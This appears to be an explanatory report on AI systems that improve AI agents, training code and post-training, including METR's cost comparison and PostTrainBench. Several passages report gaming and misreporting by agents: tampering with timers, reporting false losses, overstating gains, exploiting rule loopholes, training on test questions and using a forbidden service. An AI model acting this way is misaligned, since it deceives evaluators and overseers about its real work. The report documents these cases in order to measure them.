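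The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system by Wang and colleagues, keeps the archive but judges a possible parent by the results of all its descendants as well as its own. Suppose one agent solved five of its ten tasks but its descendants solved only ten of fifty, while another solved three of ten and its descendants thirty of fifty. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first agent if both had equally many offspring. The Huxley version would usually favour the second, because it and its descendants solved 33 of 60 tasks in total, compared with 15 of 60 for the first. It also assigns test tasks one at a time, mostly to agents that look promising, instead of giving every agent the same set.

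Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed the evidence an agent uses to edit its code. The earlier systems worked from one failed task at a time, which made it hard to tell a fault in the agent's program from a quirk of the task. The Mendel version can also compare one agent's attempts at two different tasks to find a recurring mistake. It can also compare attempts at the same task by two agents from separate branches of the archive. If one succeeded and the other failed, the failing agent studies the successful attempt and adapts the idea to its own code. The archive already holds records of these attempts, so the comparisons need no extra testing.

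Liu and colleagues ran the Huxley and Mendel versions with the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), the same starting agent, and the same budget of 24 new agents and 200 attempts at test tasks.

| Test (about 60 tasks) | Start | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% in 93 hours | 78.3% in 96 hours |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% in 44 hours | 93.2% in 40 hours |

On SWE-bench, the Mendel version's lead is three tasks out of sixty, which could easily be luck. Its lead on Polyglot is much more convincing, but these results also seem to vary a good deal from run to run. When the researchers removed only the comparison between branches, the Polyglot score fell to 74.6%, below that of the Huxley version, which has neither kind of comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of these experiments limited how many times they could repeat them.

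The program from the Polyglot run also raised Qwen's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with larger codebases, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the program from the Huxley version lowered it to 13.3%. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the Mendel program solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark. These agents worked in containers with no network access.

In the table, Qwen's agent solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks before any self-edits, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0% after two weeks. A newer frozen model probably accounts for much of the difference, though the starting programs and sets of tasks may also have differed.

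### Weco's claim to have shown recursive self-improvement

In July 2026 the company Weco AI announced results from AIDE², a system that improves an AI research agent. The newsletter The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) described them as "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement". It reported that the system had beaten two years of tuning by hand in eight unattended days.

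Weco's full report, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed in September and describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to improve a measurable result, such as the accuracy of a small model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's program. The system then grades the new research agent on a range of such jobs, using data the agent never sees, and keeps it only if it beats the best grade so far. Every version has the same budget, so unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a version cannot win just by spending more.

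The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's product, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat that product on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the search. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites.

"Recursive" is harder to justify, because the agent that did the rewriting stayed the same throughout the eight-day run. That agent was Weco's human-made product, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and it rewrote research agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash. This is the same arrangement as the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent does all the rewriting. It also weakens the comparison with two years of human work, because that work produced the agent that made the improvements.

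In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues used one of the improved agents as the rewriter. It kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did the job better than the human-made agent, and more runs would have been too expensive. AIDE² therefore shows that an AI agent can substantially improve another agent's program, but not whether the improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

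The researchers also used a separate set of programming tasks to measure reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving the intended result. The newsletter had said that the rate fell from 63% to 34%, but the September report gives a smaller fall, from 55% to 32%. The human-made agent's rate was 39%. The improvement is notable because nobody had selected for it.

As in the other systems, the models' weights never changed. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists AIDE² among methods that alter an agent's code, context and memory.

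### Do later versions improve faster?

The newer searches use much less testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested each of about 41 agents on at least sixty tasks, for a total of well over two thousand attempts, while the Huxley and Mendel versions used 200. They also finished in two to four days instead of two weeks, though on different models and hardware. But people designed these better searches. None of the systems came up with its successor's way of choosing parents or comparing failures, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit that part of itself.

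Acceleration within a single run would be stronger evidence of a feedback loop, but Zhang and colleagues do not report any. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, gains tapered off quickly when the first agent did all the rewriting, and lasted longer when improved agents did it. Self-rewriting seems to have delayed the levelling off and raised the final score. The researchers leave open whether a longer run would have kept producing improvements.

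The Mendel version stopped when it had used up its planned budget, so its final scores may not be its limit. On Polyglot, its score of 93% left little room for improvement.

The successful rewrites in Weco's run were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the gaps between them were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 attempts. The gaps did not tend to shrink, but there was little reason to expect them to, because the rewriter itself did not change. The last fourteen attempts produced no improvement.

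## Agents that speed up training code: autoresearch, AlphaEvolve and the NanoGPT speedrun

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors did not change the weights of the models they ran on. Changing weights requires training, which takes a lot of compute, so an AI could speed up AI progress by making training more efficient. Several groups have given agents a program that trains a language model and asked them to make it reach the same result sooner.

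### What the agent has to do

The result is usually a target for validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly, the target is 3.28, which corresponds to a typical *p* of about 4%.

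The agent can change almost everything except the target, the training text and the chips. It can adjust the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. It can rewrite the optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors into those changes, or rearrange the model's layers. It can also speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the chip, without changing what the model learns.

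Speeding up training code suits an agent that repeatedly proposes and tests changes, because a small model trains in minutes and the result is a single number. But two runs of identical code usually end with slightly different losses, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will see some false improvements. A faster run also only produces the same quality of model for less money. A developer with a fixed budget could use a 1% saving for about 1% more training or experiments.

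### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy gave a coding agent a program that trains a small language model. The program was 630 lines of Python, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). A plain text file told the agent what to try, what to leave alone and when to stop. Karpathy called the system autoresearch.

The agent changed the code, trained the model for about five minutes on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and checked the loss. If the loss had improved, the agent kept the change and built on it. In about two days it tried around 700 changes and kept around 20. Seven hundred five-minute runs take about 58 hours one after another, so the agent must have spent almost all of the time testing changes rather than writing them.

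Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model with 24 layers instead of 12. It reached the quality of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, in about 11% less time. Karpathy's own changes had cut this time by about 4%, from 3.04 hours to 2.91, in four days around the start of February, according to a leaderboard in the documentation of *nanochat*, his project for training small chatbots. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

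The changes were modest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, mention adjustments to the optimiser's constants, a new multiplier in one part of the model, and changes to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Any gain from a new seed is luck and should not carry over to a larger model, so the result on the larger model is reassuring. Karpathy described the changes as "real" but not yet groundbreaking research.

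Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies have used for years to tune models automatically. Those methods mostly try random variations or use evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy replied that his system was far stronger because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

The agent tuned a much smaller model and left its own weights unchanged, so, as Kahn points out, it was not improving itself. Karpathy nevertheless expects every leading AI company to use the method on its own models, with many agents tuning small models and the best ideas then being tried on larger ones. He called this "just engineering", though he conceded that it is much more complex at scale. Many tricks that help a tiny model may not help a larger one.

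### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has worked on code that trains a leading model. It uses Google's Gemini models to write variations of a program, and automatic tests score them. According to Google Cloud, an evolutionary algorithm then chooses which variations to combine and change further, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine picked parents from its archive.

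AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel that multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. It found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, Google DeepMind (2025) reported. The work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of experts' time. The two percentages imply that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so eliminating its running time entirely would have saved about 5%.

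AlphaEvolve therefore created a weak feedback loop, in which Gemini models helped make Gemini cheaper to train. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a training run as expensive as Gemini's, but it adds very little to what the next model can do, and a second pass over the same kernel would probably save less.

Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which Google's engineers had already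 worked on intensively.

### What people achieved in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much people can speed up training code. Contestants train a model with 124 million weights on eight H100 chips and try to reach a target loss as fast as possible. All the code is public, and each record builds on the one before. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

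METR examined the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Contributors had imported many of the improvements from published papers or software libraries, especially at the beginning. Switching to a new library for one of the model's central operations, for instance, gave a 30% speed-up. Imported ideas account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and newly invented ones for 1.6. (These factors multiply, so they come to about 32 after rounding.)

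Some of the inventions were also useful outside the contest. The optimiser Muon, which first appeared in the third record, cut training time by 21%, and developers later used it to train very large models such as Kimi K2.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. They include faster kernels and changes to the training schedule, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. One of the agents, Station, also found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code ignored one of its settings. Four records are too few to show that agents' contributions are shallower than people's, particularly since many recent human records were no deeper. It is also unknown how much the human partners directed the agents, or how many failed attempts came first.

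### METR's comparison of what agents and people cost

In July 2026 METR published a more controlled test and proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR first had to estimate how much work it takes humans to speed up the training. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had cut the training time by 9.8% in total. The contributors estimated that this work took 142 hours, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, but its estimates tended to be too low. For example, it estimated about seven hours for one small patch, while the contributor remembered spending forty, much of it on reading and experiments.

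After correcting for this, METR settled on roughly 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The human work behind all 82 records would have cost about $250,000.

Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One explored for about 20 hours before finding an idea that produced a 0.7% gain. Once they had a good idea, they could usually implement it quickly.

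The price of a 1% speedup stayed roughly the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This is surprising if research problems get steadily harder, as Thorstad argues, and METR doubts that the price would stay flat over a wider range. The price had risen steeply before that. In the first 18 or so records, when people were mostly importing known techniques, a 1% speedup cost only about $200, though that figure leaves out the work of inventing those techniques.

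METR then gave the task to six AI models. It had first tried starting them from record 12, a training run of about five minutes, but they seemed to have memorized later records. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. METR therefore moved the start to record 78, from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds. When asked, none of the models showed any knowledge of records after that one.

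Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the agent's own model. In early versions of the test, agents tried to cheat by interfering with the timer, reporting a false loss or loading an already trained model, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents could not edit.

The agents reported more progress than they had made. METR re-ran each reported improvement at least forty times, and the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four models made real gains, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

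At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought about 4%, so the best agent was good value for the first few thousand dollars but poor value over the whole budget.

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The human contributors were much thriftier. They mostly worked on a single chip, and each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing for all of their records together, so METR left computing out of the human cost. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste, because the agents had constant access to so many chips. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, since progress had slowed so sharply by the end.

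METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to review the two best agents' work. He would have accepted about 70% of their ideas. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of the gains for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5.

His favourite change came from GPT-5.5, which measured how long each training step took and then rewrote the code that feeds text to the chips, for a gain of 0.4%. Opus 4.8 gained 0.6–0.8% by shortening the training schedule and giving more of it to the last stage, which trains the model on longer passages.

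The maintainer rejected changes that worked only because the agent knew the exact target loss. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped training part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saved 0.5%. He described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, most of them small variations on the same few settings.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

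| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | GPT-5.5 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human improvements cost little, people overtake the agent almost immediately. If they cost a lot, the agent has nearly stopped improving by the time people catch up, so the horizon is roughly the agent's total gain multiplied by what it costs people to gain 1%. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.4%, so if a 1% gain costs people $10,000, its horizon is about $14,000.

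METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, because it could not count all the time people spent thinking or talking to one another. If so, the true horizons are longer. Starting from record 78 may also have put the agents at a disadvantage, since other agents had already found some of the easier improvements. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train their models on this task. If they do, the results would make the agents look better than they are.

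GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the two best agents, each achieved only about as much as one or two typical human records. METR concluded that agents working alone had hardly affected progress on NanoGPT. The test did not cover people working with agents, a combination that could be much more productive than either alone.

### Results with later models

The newest models in METR's test were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and later models have done considerably better. The evidence for this comes mainly from Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for automated research. That evidence is from another track of the speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimiser, the starting weights and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, however long each step takes.

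In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on this track for two weeks in May. They did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 H200 hours. Opus got the step count down to 2,930 and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, both below the human record of 2,990.

This looks much more impressive than METR's result, but the agents relied heavily on people. They could read the improvements that contestants were posting at the time, and their best programs combined and tuned those ideas. In one phase Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about a hundred times, often to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Opus repeatedly reported that it had run out of options, and in the first session it was idle for about 22 hours. After one restart, Opus happened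 to look at the latest human work and found a technique that became central to its record.

Prime Intellect later tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight H200 chips. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then reached 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best results, some of which are shown here:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of gap to human record closed |
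|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5's lead is due in large part to its much longer run. After one day it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over roughly the next week, so its progress slowed greatly but did not stop.

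GPT-5.5 did much worse here than in May, when it reached 2,950 steps. It had far more time then, and it could draw on human ideas and get help from staff. It also started later sessions from its own and Opus's earlier work. Any of these differences could explain the gap. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, even the leading models generally arrived at known techniques instead of fundamentally new ones.

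A smaller test supports the same conclusion. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, AI models tried to train an image classifier as fast as possible, starting from the existing record of 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. Fable cut the time by 7.6% with a new way of shrinking the images, but it also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to regrade its solutions to find out how much of the gain was genuine.

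METR's figures of 1–1.5% are therefore out of date as a guide to what the best agents can do. Comparing the newer models with people on cost is harder, because it would require an estimate of the human work behind the optimiser records, like the one METR made for training time.

### Why Anthropic measured a 52-fold speed-up

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports far larger gains from a test that it repeats with every new model. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

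A 52-fold speed-up cuts running time by 98%, while METR's best agent achieved a 1.5% cut. Most of the difference comes from the starting code. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the code leaves, and that it should not be taken as a real-world training speed-up.

Slow code often contains waste that any expert would recognise, such as Python code that handles numbers one at a time when a standard library could process thousands at once. Cunningham and Shetty mention an agent that sped up a program in another benchmark 142-fold by replacing code like this. The speedrun's contributors had removed such waste long before record 78.

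By a rough measure, a 1% improvement takes people several hundred times less work on Anthropic's starting code than on NanoGPT. Making a program 4 times faster is equivalent to cutting its running time by 1% about 138 times in a row, because 0.99¹³⁸ is about ¼. If a person can do that in four to eight hours on Anthropic's code, each 1% cut takes about two to three and a half minutes. METR estimated that a 1% cut on NanoGPT takes 16 hours.

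The test is still useful for comparing models, since they all start from the same code. The rise from 3 to 52 in less than a year shows that Claude became much better at this kind of work. The comparison with people is less complete, because Anthropic says how long a person would take to reach a 4-fold gain but not how far that person would get in a week or a month. This matters because agents tend to do best against people when the time or budget is small.

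### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. For the same money, an agent picks apples faster than a person, but it can reach only the lower ones, while a person can eventually reach them all.

Let *λ* be the share of improvements within the agent's reach. The amounts spent on the human and the agent are *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which they find improvements. The share that remains unfound is then

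*λ* × exp(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) × exp(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the human and the agent can pick. The second term covers the high apples, which only the human can reach, so it doesn't include the agent's spending.

Suppose that 40% of the improvements are within the agent's reach (*λ* = 0.4) and that it finds them four times as fast as a human (*r*ₕ = 1, *r*ₐ = 4). If each works alone with the same budget, they leave:

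| Amount spent | Agent leaves | Human leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 78% |
| 0.37 | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 61% | 37% |

The agent is ahead at first, but the human catches up at a spend of about 0.37, which is the agent's expenditure horizon in this example. By a spend of 1, the agent has found 98% of everything it can reach, so a second run would find almost nothing, however cheap it was. This is why an agent that matches a week of human work cannot produce two weeks' worth by running twice.

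The best plan is to use the agent first and switch to the human when another dollar buys the same progress from either. In the model this happens when spending on the agent reaches

(1 / *r*ₐ) × ln[*λ*(*r*ₐ − *r*ₕ) / ((1 − *λ*)*r*ₕ)]

With the numbers above, the switch comes at 0.17, well before the horizon. By then the agent has found 20% of the improvements, which would have cost 0.22 with a human, so the saving is only 0.05. An agent can therefore have a respectable horizon and still save its owner little money.

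The model also explains why the starting point matters. Earlier human work removes low and high apples in the same proportion, so the agent finds less in total but does just as well relative to a person. But earlier work by agents removes only the low apples and so shortens the next agent's horizon. Record 78 of the speedrun included both kinds of work.

If the model is right, a new AI system brings a jump in progress instead of a lasting acceleration. It finds the improvements that its predecessor could not, and then progress returns to the human rate until a better system arrives. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like a smooth curve.

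Agents that work on AI research can also raise their own reach, because the improvements they find go into the next generation. In a second version of the model, reach grows in proportion to the number of improvements found, once that number has passed a minimum. Let *β* be the reach that each improvement adds, and *f*(*λ*) the density of improvements just above the agent's present reach. Progress sustains itself without human help only if *β* × *f*(*λ*) is greater than 1. If the product is 1.2, a small gain in reach leads to a gain 1.2 times as large in the next generation, while at 0.8 each gain is smaller than the last and progress fades. Cunningham and Shetty offer this as a proof of concept and do not estimate the product.

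The model is hard to test because it defines a low apple as whatever an agent can find. Researchers can estimate *λ* only after an agent has levelled off, so the estimate doesn't help predict where the next agent will stop. Cunningham and Shetty's own loose estimates of what agents could contribute in March 2026 range from about a week of professional work to about a month. The newer AI models METR tested also slowed down more gradually than the formula suggests. Each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain into the thousands of dollars, whereas under the formula the gain from each doubling soon shrinks towards zero.

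The model also assumes that the apples don't move, meaning that improvements don't become easier to find. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, new human ideas gave the agents new things to combine and tune, which in effect made harder improvements easier to reach. Cunningham and Shetty recognise this but leave it out for simplicity. They also leave out the cost of experiments, which made up most of the spending in METR's runs.

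Experiment costs could matter even more for frontier models. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find plenty of improvements in prompts and agent programs, where they can test ideas cheaply. They expect fewer in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it knows whether a new pre-training method works at full scale. Agents can try ideas on small models first, as Karpathy's did, but only a large run can confirm that an improvement carries over to a large model.

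## Models that change their own weights or run their own training

The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun changed the code that trains a small model from scratch. Developers can also train an existing model further, which costs much less. Fine-tuning is a small amount of this further training on a limited set of examples. Post-training is the longer process that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. It usually includes a lot of fine-tuning. Some models now write the examples for their own fine-tuning, and some agents can run another model's entire post-training.

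### How SEAL works

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, a method in which a language model writes the material for its own fine-tuning. They compare it to a student who learns from their own notes instead of the textbook. In the main experiment, a model with seven billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B, had to take in facts from short passages. The training goes as follows:

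1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. The researchers call this list a self-edit.
2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit. To save time, it trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust the weights and leaves the weights themselves alone.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the share of correct answers is the self-edit's score.
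4. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program tests each one three times, because results vary, and keeps the best one for each passage.
5. The program fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winners, so that it learns to write more like them. The next round starts from this model.

SEAL uses the fine-tuned copies only as tests. The original model gets better at writing training material and then writes the self-edits for the next round, which makes SEAL recursive in a narrow sense.

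Let *θ* be the model's weights and *E* a self-edit. The reward *r*(*E*, *θ*) is 1 if fine-tuning on *E* counts as a success and 0 if not, and the model is trained to raise the average reward. Since *r* depends on *θ*, a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one, so the system has to collect and test new self-edits in every round.

The researchers still wrote the instruction to list what follows from a passage, and people supplied questions and answers for every passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write its own instruction template instead.

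### What SEAL gained

The researchers tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages, once with a fresh copy fine-tuned for each passage and once with a single copy that learned all 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL's training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
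| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Training on the model's own statements helped more, even before SEAL's training, which added another seven points in the single-passage test. Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that SEAL's statements beat those from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In the single-passage test, that lead is about seven questions out of 974, which could be luck. The 4.4-point lead with 200 passages is more convincing.

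Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. The researchers think the model soon settled on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts. Asking for longer lists also raised the scores without reward training, and the training still added about as much on top of that.

The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For its self-edit here, the model chooses which ready-made tools will create extra training examples, for instance by rotating the grids, and sets the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

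After practice on eleven puzzles, a model with one billion weights wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the practice and none without fine-tuning. The researchers had chosen puzzles that this small model could solve with good settings, and settings tuned by hand solved all eight. The result shows that a model can learn to choose sensible training settings from a menu, but it is weak evidence of how well SEAL would do on ARC as a whole.

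### Slow trials and lost knowledge

Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to fine-tune a whole model and then question it. That is very slow for this kind of training, where checking an answer to a maths problem can be as simple as comparing two strings of text. One round with the passages needed 750 trials (50 passages, five self-edits per passage, three trials per self-edit) and took about six hours on two H100 chips.

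A bigger problem is making the edits last. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, kept every update, and after each one retested the model on questions about earlier passages. Its scores gradually fell as the edits accumulated, though they never collapsed completely. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many facts in the same weights, so an update that adds new facts can damage the old ones.

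An agent that adds a search script to its own program has less of this problem, since its other scripts don't change. A careful system that edits its weights would have to retest a sample of everything the model could do before, and that sample grows with each edit. SEAL had no protection against forgetting. The SEAL paper suggests penalising self-edits that lower scores on earlier tasks, which could help but would make every trial longer.

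SEAL scored only about three points lower when it learned 200 passages together than when it learned them separately. Saving up new material and training on it all at once may therefore be safer than making many small edits, but the model would go longer between updates.

### PostTrainBench: agents that train another model

SEAL's model wrote the data while a fixed program did the training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, a target test, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. The agent itself has to find or make the data, write the training code, run it and hand in a better model. The benchmark combines four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion weights with seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling (using software tools correctly), creative writing and health advice.

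The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests where the developers' own post-training raised scores less. A point on the science questions therefore counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in the original paper, published in March 2026, with 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and their developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The base models reached 18.1% without any training when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt.

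The agents sometimes beat the developers on a single test. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. The comparison favors the agent, which trained the model only for function calling, while Google was building a general assistant. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, which tracks the results, treats the overall score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That fairly describes the agent, but each model it submits is specialized.

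In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions, and a single bad guess used up more than half of that time. The agent collected about 203,000 examples and started a training run that would have taken nearly fifteen hours, but it hit a time limit after almost six. The agent completed only two useful training runs in the four hours left. The first used 20,000 examples and produced a model that solved 28.7% of the problems. The second used 30,000 and raised this to 37.3%.

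Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoTrainess* that post-training requires an agent to do more than code. It also has to plan, build suitable data, keep training runs stable and remember what it has tried over many hours. Extra time didn't necessarily help the agents in PostTrainBench. Opus 4.5's performance levelled off after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed twenty hours, agents often stopped before using ten.

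### Newer scores

Later agents have done much better. On one of the small models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, against 44.8% for the developer's version. *RSI-Prime* (2026) gives results for newer agents on version 1.2 of the benchmark, with Qwen3-4B as the model to train:

| Agent's model | Agent program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 50.8% |
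| Claude Opus 5 | Locus | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 47.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex CLI | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 39.9% |

These figures cover one model instead of four, and version 1.2 weights the tests differently, so they don't show that Astra has caught up with the 51.1% from March. In the two rows for Opus 5, changing the agent program added ten points, so part of what looks like skill at training depends on software that is quick to edit.

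*Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares agents with people more directly. In its post-training task, a human recipe scored 0.539, Opus 5.5 scored 0.533 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.530, and the differences were not statistically significant. Some agents beat the human baselines in pre-training and in mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training, where Opus 5.5 scored 0.319 against the human baseline's 0.175. The best agents therefore seem to have gone from far behind people to roughly level with them on small post-training jobs within a year, at least when compared with a fixed human recipe rather than a team that can keep improving it.

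### Rule-breaking

Rank and colleagues told the agents not to train on the test questions and not to submit any model except the one they had been given. An AI judge read each run's code, and a run that broke the rules got the untrained model's score.

The judge flagged 23 cases of test material in the training data, involving five agents. One agent gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. Another used an outside AI service to write training data, hours after noting that the rules forbade this. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

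Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, so ability alone can't explain the flags.

If a model memorised the test in an unattended loop, the next round would build on that model. In *Athanor* (2026), four Opus 5.5 agents spend 104 hours post-training Qwen3-4B. To guard against memorisation, the paper pairs every test the agents can see with a hidden one, which measures the same ability with material from another source, a later period or a type of task the agents never saw.

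### A-Evolve-Training: four rounds on a larger model

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tried the same kind of work on a model about ten times as large, a Nemotron model from NVIDIA with 30 billion weights. They entered the results in a public contest run by NVIDIA, made up of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden rule.

In each round, eight identical agents started from the same code, which people had written and checked. One ran it without major changes to show how much the scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data or a new training schedule. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the plan for the next round. The researchers did not intervene during the several weeks between the start and the final entry.

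| Round | Internal score | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

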